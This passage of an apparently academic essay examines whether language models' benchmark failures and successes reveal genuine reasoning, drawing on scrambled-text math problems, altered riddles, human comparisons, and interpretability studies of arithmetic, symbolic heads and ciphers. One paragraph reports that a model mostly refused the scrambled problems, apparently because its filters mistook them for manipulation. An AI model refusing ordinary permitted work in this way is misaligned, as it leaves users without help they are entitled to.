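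Blaming every failure on some unnamed extra demand is as empty as attributing every success to some unnamed shortcut. Someone defending a model's ability should name the demand and show that removing it restores accuracy without giving away the answer. For example, misunderstanding the number base is a poor explanation of GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy on base-nine sums. The model could name the next number in base nine 90% of the time. Even if it misunderstood the base in the other 10% of cases and got all of those sums wrong, it would have got only about 43% (38.6/0.9) of the remaining sums right, compared with 98% in base ten.

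### Solving problems in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The transformations scrambled the text but left the mathematics unchanged. The models were told how each transformation worked, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation.

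| Kind of change | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Wording | "not not" before numbers and adjectives; terms replaced by their opposites; terms wrapped in symbols, such as "3(morning)" for "morning" |
| Two problems interleaved | line by line; word by word; character by character |
| Order reversed | of the sentences; of the words; of the characters in each word |
| Text laid out in a grid | in a zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; along the rows, alternately rightwards and leftwards; along the columns, alternately down and up |

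The strongest models lost little accuracy, with average drops over the 13 transformations of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, so its score is almost no evidence of its competence. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model.

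Golikov and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is often overfitted to the usual presentation of text. But a model that can't put the characters back into words never gets as far as the problem. Let *d* be the probability that a model decodes the text correctly, and *s* the probability that it then solves the problem. If it never gets the answer without decoding the text, then

accuracy = *d* × *s*.

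Since *d* can't exceed 1, *s* is at least as high as the accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, so its *s* was at least 0.99. When the text ran up and down the columns, it scored 65%. The mathematics was the same, so if the columns affected only the decoding, *d* was about 0.65/0.99, or 0.66. The 65% alone would greatly understate how well the model could solve these problems.

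The open models' errors are harder to interpret. Qwen3 scored 16% with the rows, about 1% with the columns, and 0% on some transformations that split words into single characters. Golikov and colleagues report no score for decoding alone, which would have shown how often the models got as far as the mathematics. They also stopped each answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit.

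To look for errors that didn't come from decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem after solving the others. The proprietary models were less affected. Since there was nothing to decode, the earlier problems and the models' own work on them must have made the last one harder. This is direct evidence that a model can fail to solve a problem it would often solve if given that problem alone.

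It also suggests that scrambled text might lower accuracy even when the model decodes it correctly, because the model has to write out the decoded text before it starts on the mathematics. But the experiment doesn't show how many errors on the scrambled problems have this cause. To find out, researchers could save each model's decoded text and give it back in a new prompt.

The benchmark also leaves one shortcut in place. It doesn't change the numbers or answers, so a model that decodes a problem and recognises it can recall the published answer. GPT-5.4's small drop in accuracy is good evidence that it can read strange text and keep track of its content, but isn't evidence that it worked out the answers.

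### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions where memory could also hurt, whereas in the scrambled problems it could only help. They changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

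The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones. The table gives percentage accuracy, with any logically valid answer counted as right.

| Who answered | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
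| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

People scored much higher on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, while all nine models scored lower. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted only one intended answer to each riddle, people's scores fell to 36.7% on the genuine riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones, but the pattern was the same.

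To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and 0.76 on the altered version. If the chance of a right answer would otherwise be 50%, it would rise to about 59% on the original and fall to about 43% on the altered version.

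Recall explains many of the errors, but not most of the right answers to the altered riddles. The original answer is still valid for about three of the 30. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday could also have a horse called Sunday. A model that always gave the original answer would therefore score about 10%, well below even Claude Opus 4.6. Models can also know a riddle and still avoid the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but scored 51 points higher on the altered ones.

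Claude Opus 4.6 can very likely work out which day follows Sunday, so the altered riddles clearly understate that ability, and the remembered answers look like interference. But Fascendini and colleagues want to know whether models choose an approach that suits the question, and a model that treats a plain question as a trick question has failed to do this. Whether the remembered answers excuse the errors or are themselves the failure therefore depends on how finely the capability is defined, a problem that Grzankowski and colleagues raise.

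Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that looking for a trick is rational because most questions that sound like riddles have one. They reply that the models still don't check the content to see whether a trick is needed. This is too strong, because the content made a considerable difference to how the models responded. They used what the paper calls inventive reasoning on 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones.

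We can use the formula for *R* from HANS to separate this sensitivity from a default tendency to look for a trick. The difference between the two rates gives an *R* of 0.33 for the models. People used inventive reasoning at rates of 63.3% and 11.6%, which gives an *R* of 0.52. On the remaining questions, the models looked for a trick about 74% of the time and people about 24%. So people were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but the difference in defaults was larger. These figures are rough because a few of the genuine riddles have literal answers.

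The conditions differed for people and models. People had no time limit, while Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used an extended reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 had used a very high reasoning setting on the scrambled problems. The researchers also excluded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people who know a riddle by heart would do on its altered version. Some might well answer before noticing the change.

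### Mistakes that people make too

There is better evidence that people's reasoning depends on what a problem is about. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several older language models the same logic problems. One argument was that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. Another was that all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. Both are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. But people accept the argument about essays much more often, because its conclusion is easy to believe.

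Like people, the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On much simpler inferences about which of two things is bigger, content had no significant effect on the accuracy of either.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task. It shows four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The correct cards to turn over to test the rule are D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule, while a 3 can have anything on the back. The task is easier with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21".

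People had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. Overall, they didn't do significantly better than that. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and, like them, tended to do better with realistic rules.

If we applied the robustness argument to these results, we would have to doubt that people can reason logically at all. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and depend on content, in both people and models. On that view, it is normal for a reasoner to be less accurate on problems with strange or unbelievable content.

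However, the similarity to people doesn't show that the models reason as people do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models' bias may come from learning that beliefs about the world are usually a good guide to the right answer, as people perhaps do, or that the models may just be copying mistakes from text that people wrote. The errors on the Wason task also differed between people and models. People most often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. The models made this error less often, but chose a card like F more often than people did.

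There is less evidence about irrelevant details. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language* sets out to test, partly by adding irrelevant numbers, whether children rely more on the usual form of school problems as they gain experience. If they do, it would not be surprising for a good pupil to use every number out of habit.

*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 who had taken part in mathematics competitions. The study used five versions of each of 25 counting problems, such as how many ways three girls can divide nine pearls. One version of the pearl problem adds that the girls are divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. Each student saw only one version of each problem.

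Adding such details lowered the students' accuracy from 78% to 64% and GPT-4's from 82% to 77%. Neither drop was statistically significant. Nikolaiev and colleagues conclude that the changes to the problems didn't affect the students, but the students' drop was nearly three times as large as GPT-4's, and an experiment with 25 problems can easily miss a real effect. The analysis also used only the top five of the seven students in each group.

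On some problems, GPT-4 did much worse than the students. One problem about routes between cities had the answer 3 × 5 = 15. A longer version, told as a story, added a choice of seven horses that didn't affect the answer. GPT-4 multiplied by seven and was wrong in all five attempts, while all five students got it right.

### When a comparison with people is informative

Human scores are a good check on whether a variant is fair. Five students all ignored the horses in the problem about the journey, which is some evidence that the question is clear, even though different horses could be counted as different ways to travel. People scored 80.5% on the altered riddles, so most of the riddles had an answer that people could find. Golikov and colleagues say that anyone with pen and paper could easily decode their scrambled problems, but they report no test with people, so we don't know how many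 mistakes people would make.

A comparison of abilities also requires that people and models face similar demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where they didn't. One group of researchers found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

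How a model compares with humans also depends on which humans are tested. On HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and the crowd workers 76%, so a model with 85% would do better than the crowd workers but worse than the linguists. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against what Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, which is judging other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. One form is requiring near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips.

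Similar total scores are also weak evidence of equal ability. The models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8% across genuine and altered riddles, but the models did well on one kind and people on the other. Separate scores for each kind of item are much more informative than the average.

According to Lampinen and colleagues, academic mathematicians score below 50% on the Wason task with arbitrary rules. We don't conclude that they can't reason about "if" and "then", because they do it successfully in their proofs. A model that makes the same mistake could have the same competence, but we would need similar evidence from its other work, and we would have to check that shortcuts didn't produce that work.

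## What internal evidence says about the remaining correct answers

Two models can get the same score using different methods. Li and Webb (2026) deliberately produced such a case in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small language models to continue patterns of arbitrary numbered tokens. If the tokens were words, a model might be given the example "lamp river river", then "stone cup", and have to answer "cup", because the example repeats its second word. If the example were "river lamp river" instead, the right answer would be "stone".

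In some training sets, any token could play either role. In others, each token had a fixed role, with half appearing only in the first role and half only in the second. A model trained on fixed roles can use the last token of an example alone to determine which token to repeat, without comparing it with the earlier ones. Models trained on either kind of set scored close to 100% on new items like those they had trained on.

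Li and Webb then changed the models' internal activity at the last word of the example, subtracting the average activity for one rule and adding the average for the other. This should make a model that represents the rule switch its answer. Models trained with free roles switched 98% of the time and models trained with fixed roles almost never did, a difference that accuracy had not revealed.

### Which processes count as reasoning

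The kind of search that Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning resembles looking up a word in a printed dictionary. The reader opens it somewhere, turns back or forward depending on the word they see, and stops at the right one. In symbols, a search passes through states

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁),

where *x* is the problem, each state determines the next step, and *k* is the first point at which the state meets the goal.

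A language model produces each token in a *forward pass*, one run of the text through a fixed number of layers. It can't add layers for a harder problem, so Nwadike and colleagues think it has to write down intermediate steps to carry out searches of arbitrary length.

Under their definition, whether a model counts as reasoning also depends on how many similar problems it has seen. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may need to reason to solve a fourth. After 10,000, it may solve the next one by comprehension, which they compare to muscle memory.

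A looser definition would count as reasoning any process that reaches a conclusion by using the relations that make it follow. Under this definition, comparing the last word of Li and Webb's example with the first two would be very simple reasoning, but recognising the last word as one that always comes second would not, although both happen within a single pass.

Both definitions concern the process, so a researcher needs evidence beyond final answers. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking a model's written steps for *validity* (whether they are correct and consistent) and *faithfulness* (whether they reflect what the model relied on). To test faithfulness, a researcher can change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can also take place inside the network, but point out that outsiders can't inspect the internals of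 many leading models. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from smaller or older models that their developers have published.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers and answers were between 0 and 1,000, a range in which the model treats each number as a single token, and the model had to answer immediately.

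The researchers first used *activation patching* to find the parts of the network that the answer depends on. They replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much less likely the right answer became. A few *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operation to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. Together, these heads and neurons are called a *circuit*.

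About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the right answer, and each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

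Such rules could combine to pick out one answer. Suppose one favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 130 to 165, and a third favours results ending in 8, because subtracting a number ending in 8 from one ending in 6 gives a last digit of 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. In the network, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers it favours, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

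Two experiments tested whether the rules produce the right answers. In one, disabling every neuron for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums to which that rule applied, and by less on other sums. In the other, researchers chose neurons separately for each sum, and disabling those whose rules applied to it did much more damage than disabling the same number whose rules didn't. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. This isn't just general damage to the network, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier work found removing such neurons leaves many abilities other than arithmetic comparatively intact.

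Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. Their measure compares the *logit*, or raw score, of the right answer with the highest logit of any token, so the figure doesn't mean that the circuit produces 96% of the right answers. A circuit that always ranked the right answer a close second could get a high value and answer every sum wrongly. That probably isn't what happened, but the figure can't rule it out. It also describes the circuit before the researchers sorted its neurons into rules, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the accuracy the rules explain. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule, counting a match when a neuron's pattern and the rule overlapped by more than 60%.

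The rules explain fairly well how Llama3-8B gets a sum right, but much less well which sums it gets wrong. The researchers located the circuit using only sums that the model got right, and later compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more rules applied to the sums with wrong answers, and the rules added only slightly less to the correct number's score in those cases.

### Heads that track a word's role

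*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a more general method in Llama3-70B. The task resembled Li and Webb's, but with two complete examples before the unfinished one. The model got 95% of 2,000 prompts right, whereas copying one of the last two words at random would give 50%.

"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" describes three stages, each with its own attention heads. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* connect the last word of an example to the earlier copy of that word and represent the word's role. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these roles to predict the role of the missing word. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

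Activation patching can separate the effect of a word from the effect of its role. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the word has the first role in one and the second role in the other. When Yang and colleagues moved activity at this position from one prompt to the other, the model's output shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. Because the word was the same in both prompts, its role must have caused the shift.

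They also disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds of head. When they instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the heads in the model before the probability fell to zero.

These effects are large, but the patching experiments used only 20 prompts and the disabling experiments another 20. The model had answered all the patching prompts correctly, and the effects were changes in logits. The results therefore show how the model can get such items right, but not that this method accounts for all of the 95%. Yang and colleagues also found that the supposedly abstract heads kept some information about the particular words. They suggest that this may be why believable content affects language models' logical reasoning,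 as Lampinen and colleagues found.

Li and Webb's follow-up shows that a model's method depends heavily on training and can change while its score stays nearly the same. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, their models could handle new items, but switched answers only 5% of the time when the researchers swapped the rule internally. With ten rules, the rate was 95%. The rate also rose sharply when the researchers kept training models with small vocabularies long after they had reached 95% accuracy.

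They also tested models on items that reversed the roles the tokens had played in training, so the fixed-role shortcut gave the wrong answer on every item. Models with a small vocabulary failed after training with fixed roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed even after the same training, so having a perfect shortcut available in training didn't guarantee that models would depend on it.

### An unfamiliar rule built on a familiar one

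Wu and colleagues had to infer from scores how GPT-4 handled changed rules, whereas Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, examined the internal workings of open models during a counterfactual task. The prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to infer that 3 + 3 is 7. All six models could do this to some extent and did better with more examples.

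On the changed task, with 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 9B got 86 of 100 sums right. Replacing the output of six attention heads with the same heads' output on ordinary sums reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

A model that ignores the changed rule would also score 0%, so all 86 points of residual accuracy on these items depend on information that passes through the six heads. The network still appears to use ordinary addition, calculating the usual sum and then changing it, much as a person might.

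The model adds one through several heads working together. If the usual answer is *x*, one head makes *x* + 1 more likely, another makes *x* − 1 less likely, a third makes every digit above *x* more likely, and a fourth makes *x* itself less likely. Ye and colleagues added the combined output of nine such heads to the model's activity on a prompt where it only had to repeat a digit, and this shifted the digit up by one. Each head looks like a heuristic when examined alone, but together they compute *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in base-8 addition and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet.

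### Three influences on decoding a cipher

Researchers can also learn about a model's method from the pattern of its answers, without access to the network. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on words in which every letter had been moved forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "CAT" becomes "FDW".

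When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers by answering directly, it got no words right for most shifts. When it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying calculation.

Prabhakar and colleagues wanted to separate three influences on the 32%:

- *Memorisation* should help most with familiar shifts. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, although it needs the most steps, since 13 places is the furthest one can go in either direction.
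- *Noisy reasoning* means working step by step with some chance of error at each step. If moving one place succeeds 99% of the time, a seven-letter word comes out right 81% of the time with a shift of three (0.99²¹), but only 43% of the time with a shift of 12 (0.99⁸⁴).
- *Probability* should help when the answer is a common word such as "mariner", and hurt when it is a string like "xcbrouw".

One study tested all 25 shifts of a shift cipher on 100 seven-letter strings from each of five levels of probability. It then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer. The predictors included the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift in a large collection of web text, and the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n* for a shift of *n*. All three had statistically significant effects (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵).

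With 12,500 items, even a small effect can be statistically significant, and the regression doesn't show how much each of the three factors contributed to accuracy. The table is more informative because it shows, for each 100 words at two of the shifts, whether the letters GPT-4 wrote down spelled the right answer and whether its final answer was right.

| Shift and answer | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
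|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 16 common words and 16 nonsense strings, yet its final answer was right for 70 common words and only 26 nonsense strings. The probability of the answer did not affect the decoding here, but it strongly affected what GPT-4 did afterwards. It could turn the letters S, T, A, Z into "STAY", which fixes a decoding error if the answer is "STAY" but introduces an error if the answer is "STAZ".

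The letters are still useful. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, accuracy dropped to about the level of answering directly. A nearly correct set of letters narrows down the possible words, and GPT-4 can then guess the right one. Many of the 55 right answers in the third row probably combine decoding and guesswork.

The nonsense strings help to separate recall from guesswork. After writing wrong letters, GPT-4 corrected 19 of these strings when the shift was 13, but only one when it was 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, for the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4 had a second, memorised way to get from the coded text to the answer. Strings like "xcbrouw" are very unlikely to appear in the training data along with their coded versions, so GPT-4 had probably memorised which letter stands for which rather than a list of answers.

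These two shifts may not be typical. Prabhakar and colleagues write that accuracy was generally lower than GPT-4 would have achieved by just joining its letters, but it was higher in three of the four rows.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, disrupted a model's written steps to see whether its answers depended on them. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 50,000 equations such as

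−4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122.

One version learned to state each operation and the resulting equation. For example, it would subtract 10 from both sides to get −4(2*x* + 13) = −132, then divide by −4 to get 2*x* + 13 = 33, and continue until it reached *x* = 10. Another version listed only the operations, and a third gave the answer directly.

The researchers measured *final-answer accuracy*, the share of problems where the model gave the right value of *x*, and *derivation accuracy*, which also requires the right operations and so can never be higher. To check the operations, a program applies the ones the model listed to the original equation, in order, and tests whether they lead to the correct simplified form. It ignores any equations the model wrote along the way.

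Final-answer accuracy was 97.3% for the version that wrote every equation. The version that only listed operations reached 58.7%, barely above the 56.4% for the version that answered directly. In the version that only listed operations, 16.6% of the right answers followed an incorrect derivation, compared with none in the version that wrote every equation.

Next, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as dividing both sides by 5. This doesn't change *x*, but a model that relies on its steps has to continue from a different equation. The table shows the results for 1,000 test problems.

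| Version | Chance of disruption per step | Right answers | Share of these with a disrupted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every equation | 20% | 333 | 26.4% |
| Writes every equation | 30% | 190 | 34.2% |
| Only lists operations | 20% | 473 | 65.3% |
| Only lists operations | 30% | 428 | 79.4% |

At the higher rate, the version that wrote every equation got about 65 disrupted problems right, compared with about 340 for the version that only listed operations. Treating robustness as a sign of reasoning would wrongly favor the version that only listed operations, since up to 35% of its right answers followed incorrect derivations, compared with at most 3% for the version that wrote every equation.

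A model can keep giving right answers after a bad step because it wasn't using its steps. If it gets the answer from patterns in the original equation, a random operation in a later step changes little. Robustness to new names is a good sign, because a good reasoner's answer shouldn't depend on the names in a problem. But the answer should depend on the reasoner's working, so errors in the working will sometimes cause errors in the answer.

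Nadgir and colleagues considered two other explanations of the robust answers. The model might have reasoned step by step but skipped the inserted operation, or it might have treated that operation as the correct one. They recalculated derivation accuracy under each assumption, and neither result followed the trend in final-answer accuracy. They also replaced an equation in the middle of a solution with one from another problem. Models that often wrote equations tended to solve the new one, as expected if each step depended on the one before.

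Calling the alternative "pattern recognition" goes a little further than the evidence. The version without written steps got 56.4% right. Answers to the linear problems ranged over 25 whole numbers, so guessing on those would be right about 4% of the time. This version might have learned surface patterns or done some of the algebra within a single pass. Either explanation could also account for why accuracy fell quickly on longer problems in the version that only listed operations.

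The version that wrote every equation may also have failed because of arithmetic errors, which have little to do with algebra. Dividing by 5 often produces awkward fractions, and Nadgir and colleagues had designed the training problems to avoid very large ones. An error in one fraction carries over into every later equation.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on GSM8K when they could see only the problem and the most recent part of their own working, about a tenth of the usual length. This suggests that they can solve such problems through a chain of local steps. In a control test, Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its accuracy when it could see the latest 70 tokens of its working, but its accuracy fell to zero when it saw 70 random tokens from its working instead. That comparison is not very fair, because a model that can't see the words it has just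 written will struggle to write anything.

### Does a mechanism replace an ability or realise it?

Finding a mechanism inside a model shows that an ability was an illusion only if the mechanism and the ability are competing explanations of the model's behavior. Grzankowski and colleagues require this kind of competition for any debunking argument. Without it, the mechanism may just be how the ability works.

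Nikankin and colleagues consider the bag of heuristics less than a robust algorithm. They think a genuine algorithm for arithmetic would in theory work on every sum, while no heuristic is likely to cover all possible results. Someone who agrees could add that a larger set of rules is still the same kind of method. A child who has learned column subtraction can subtract numbers of any length, but rules about ranges below 1,000 don't help with larger numbers.

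The opposite view is that this standard is too demanding for individual parts. The heads that Ye and colleagues studied add one only in combination. If rules about size and last digits together pick out the right answer to every subtraction problem with numbers up to 1,000, they are a method of subtraction for that range, though a limited one, like most people's mental arithmetic.

I̶n̶ HANS, parts of a shortcut even turn out to be necessary for avoiding it.

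Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, trained BERT on MNLI until it got some conflict items right, then looked for smaller networks inside it by removing attention heads. Networks with about 70% of the parts removed still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed nearly all the conflict items, as the overlap heuristic predicts. Nine heads remained in every smaller network, and four of them connected words that occur in both sentences.

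Disabling these nine heads sharply lowered BERT's accuracy on the conflict items, when it should have raised it if the shortcut and the ability competed inside BERT. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned to get conflict items right by adding heads that use the output of the original nine. This makes sense, because heads that serve the shortcut can also serve the ability. A model can't detect that "doctor" and "lawyer" have changed places without first detecting that both words occur twice.

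The main question is whether the mechanism responds to the relation that makes an answer right. Suppose that some of the model's right answers on the hotel test come from neurons that respond to the word "no" in the facts by pushing the model towards "yes". If the facts are that every guest has a key and Tom has no key, "yes" is the right answer to whether it follows that Tom is not a guest. If the facts are that every guest has a key and Tom is no guest, "yes" is the wrong answer to whether it follows that Tom has no key, because he may be the cleaner and have one too.

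Suppose instead that the neurons respond only when Tom lacks something that every guest has and the conclusion is that he isn't a guest. This pattern is also simple, but the conclusion follows whenever it occurs. Finding these neurons would explain how the model can tell what follows, at least for arguments of this form, whereas finding the first set would replace the claim that it can tell.

To replace the ability claim, a mechanism has to explain the right answers that the original shortcut left unexplained, such as those on conflict items. It must also explain the model's errors, because many mechanisms would fit a sample of easy items or the successes alone. And it must produce the right answers without using the relation in question. If it does, the model should make errors on new items where the relation changes and the mechanism's cue stays the same. For example, a researcher who has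 found neurons that respond to "no" can write items that keep the word but change the relation. Disabling the mechanism should also remove the right answers it is meant to explain.

By this standard, Llama3-8B's arithmetic rules don't undermine the claim that it can subtract small numbers, because they use the size and other properties of both numbers, which determine the answer. The rules are evidence against the stronger claim that it has one procedure for numbers of any length. We can also infer little from them about its accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, where a model must first decide which numbers to subtract.

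The attention heads that Yang and colleagues identified are easier to classify. They respond to which words match, and the rule is only about which words match, so the heads are one way of implementing the ability to follow it. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the same heads contribute to planning or mathematics.

Whether GPT-4's correct answers on ciphers show decoding depends on the item. When the answer is a common word but the letters GPT-4 wrote out are wrong, it did not decode the whole word, and a preference for likely words explains part of its success. When the answer is a nonsense string and the shift is 4, that preference works against the right answer. GPT-4 got only eight of these 100 strings right, but in seven of the eight it had first decoded the letters correctly. Those seven are better evidence that it can decode than its much higher overall accuracy on common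 words.
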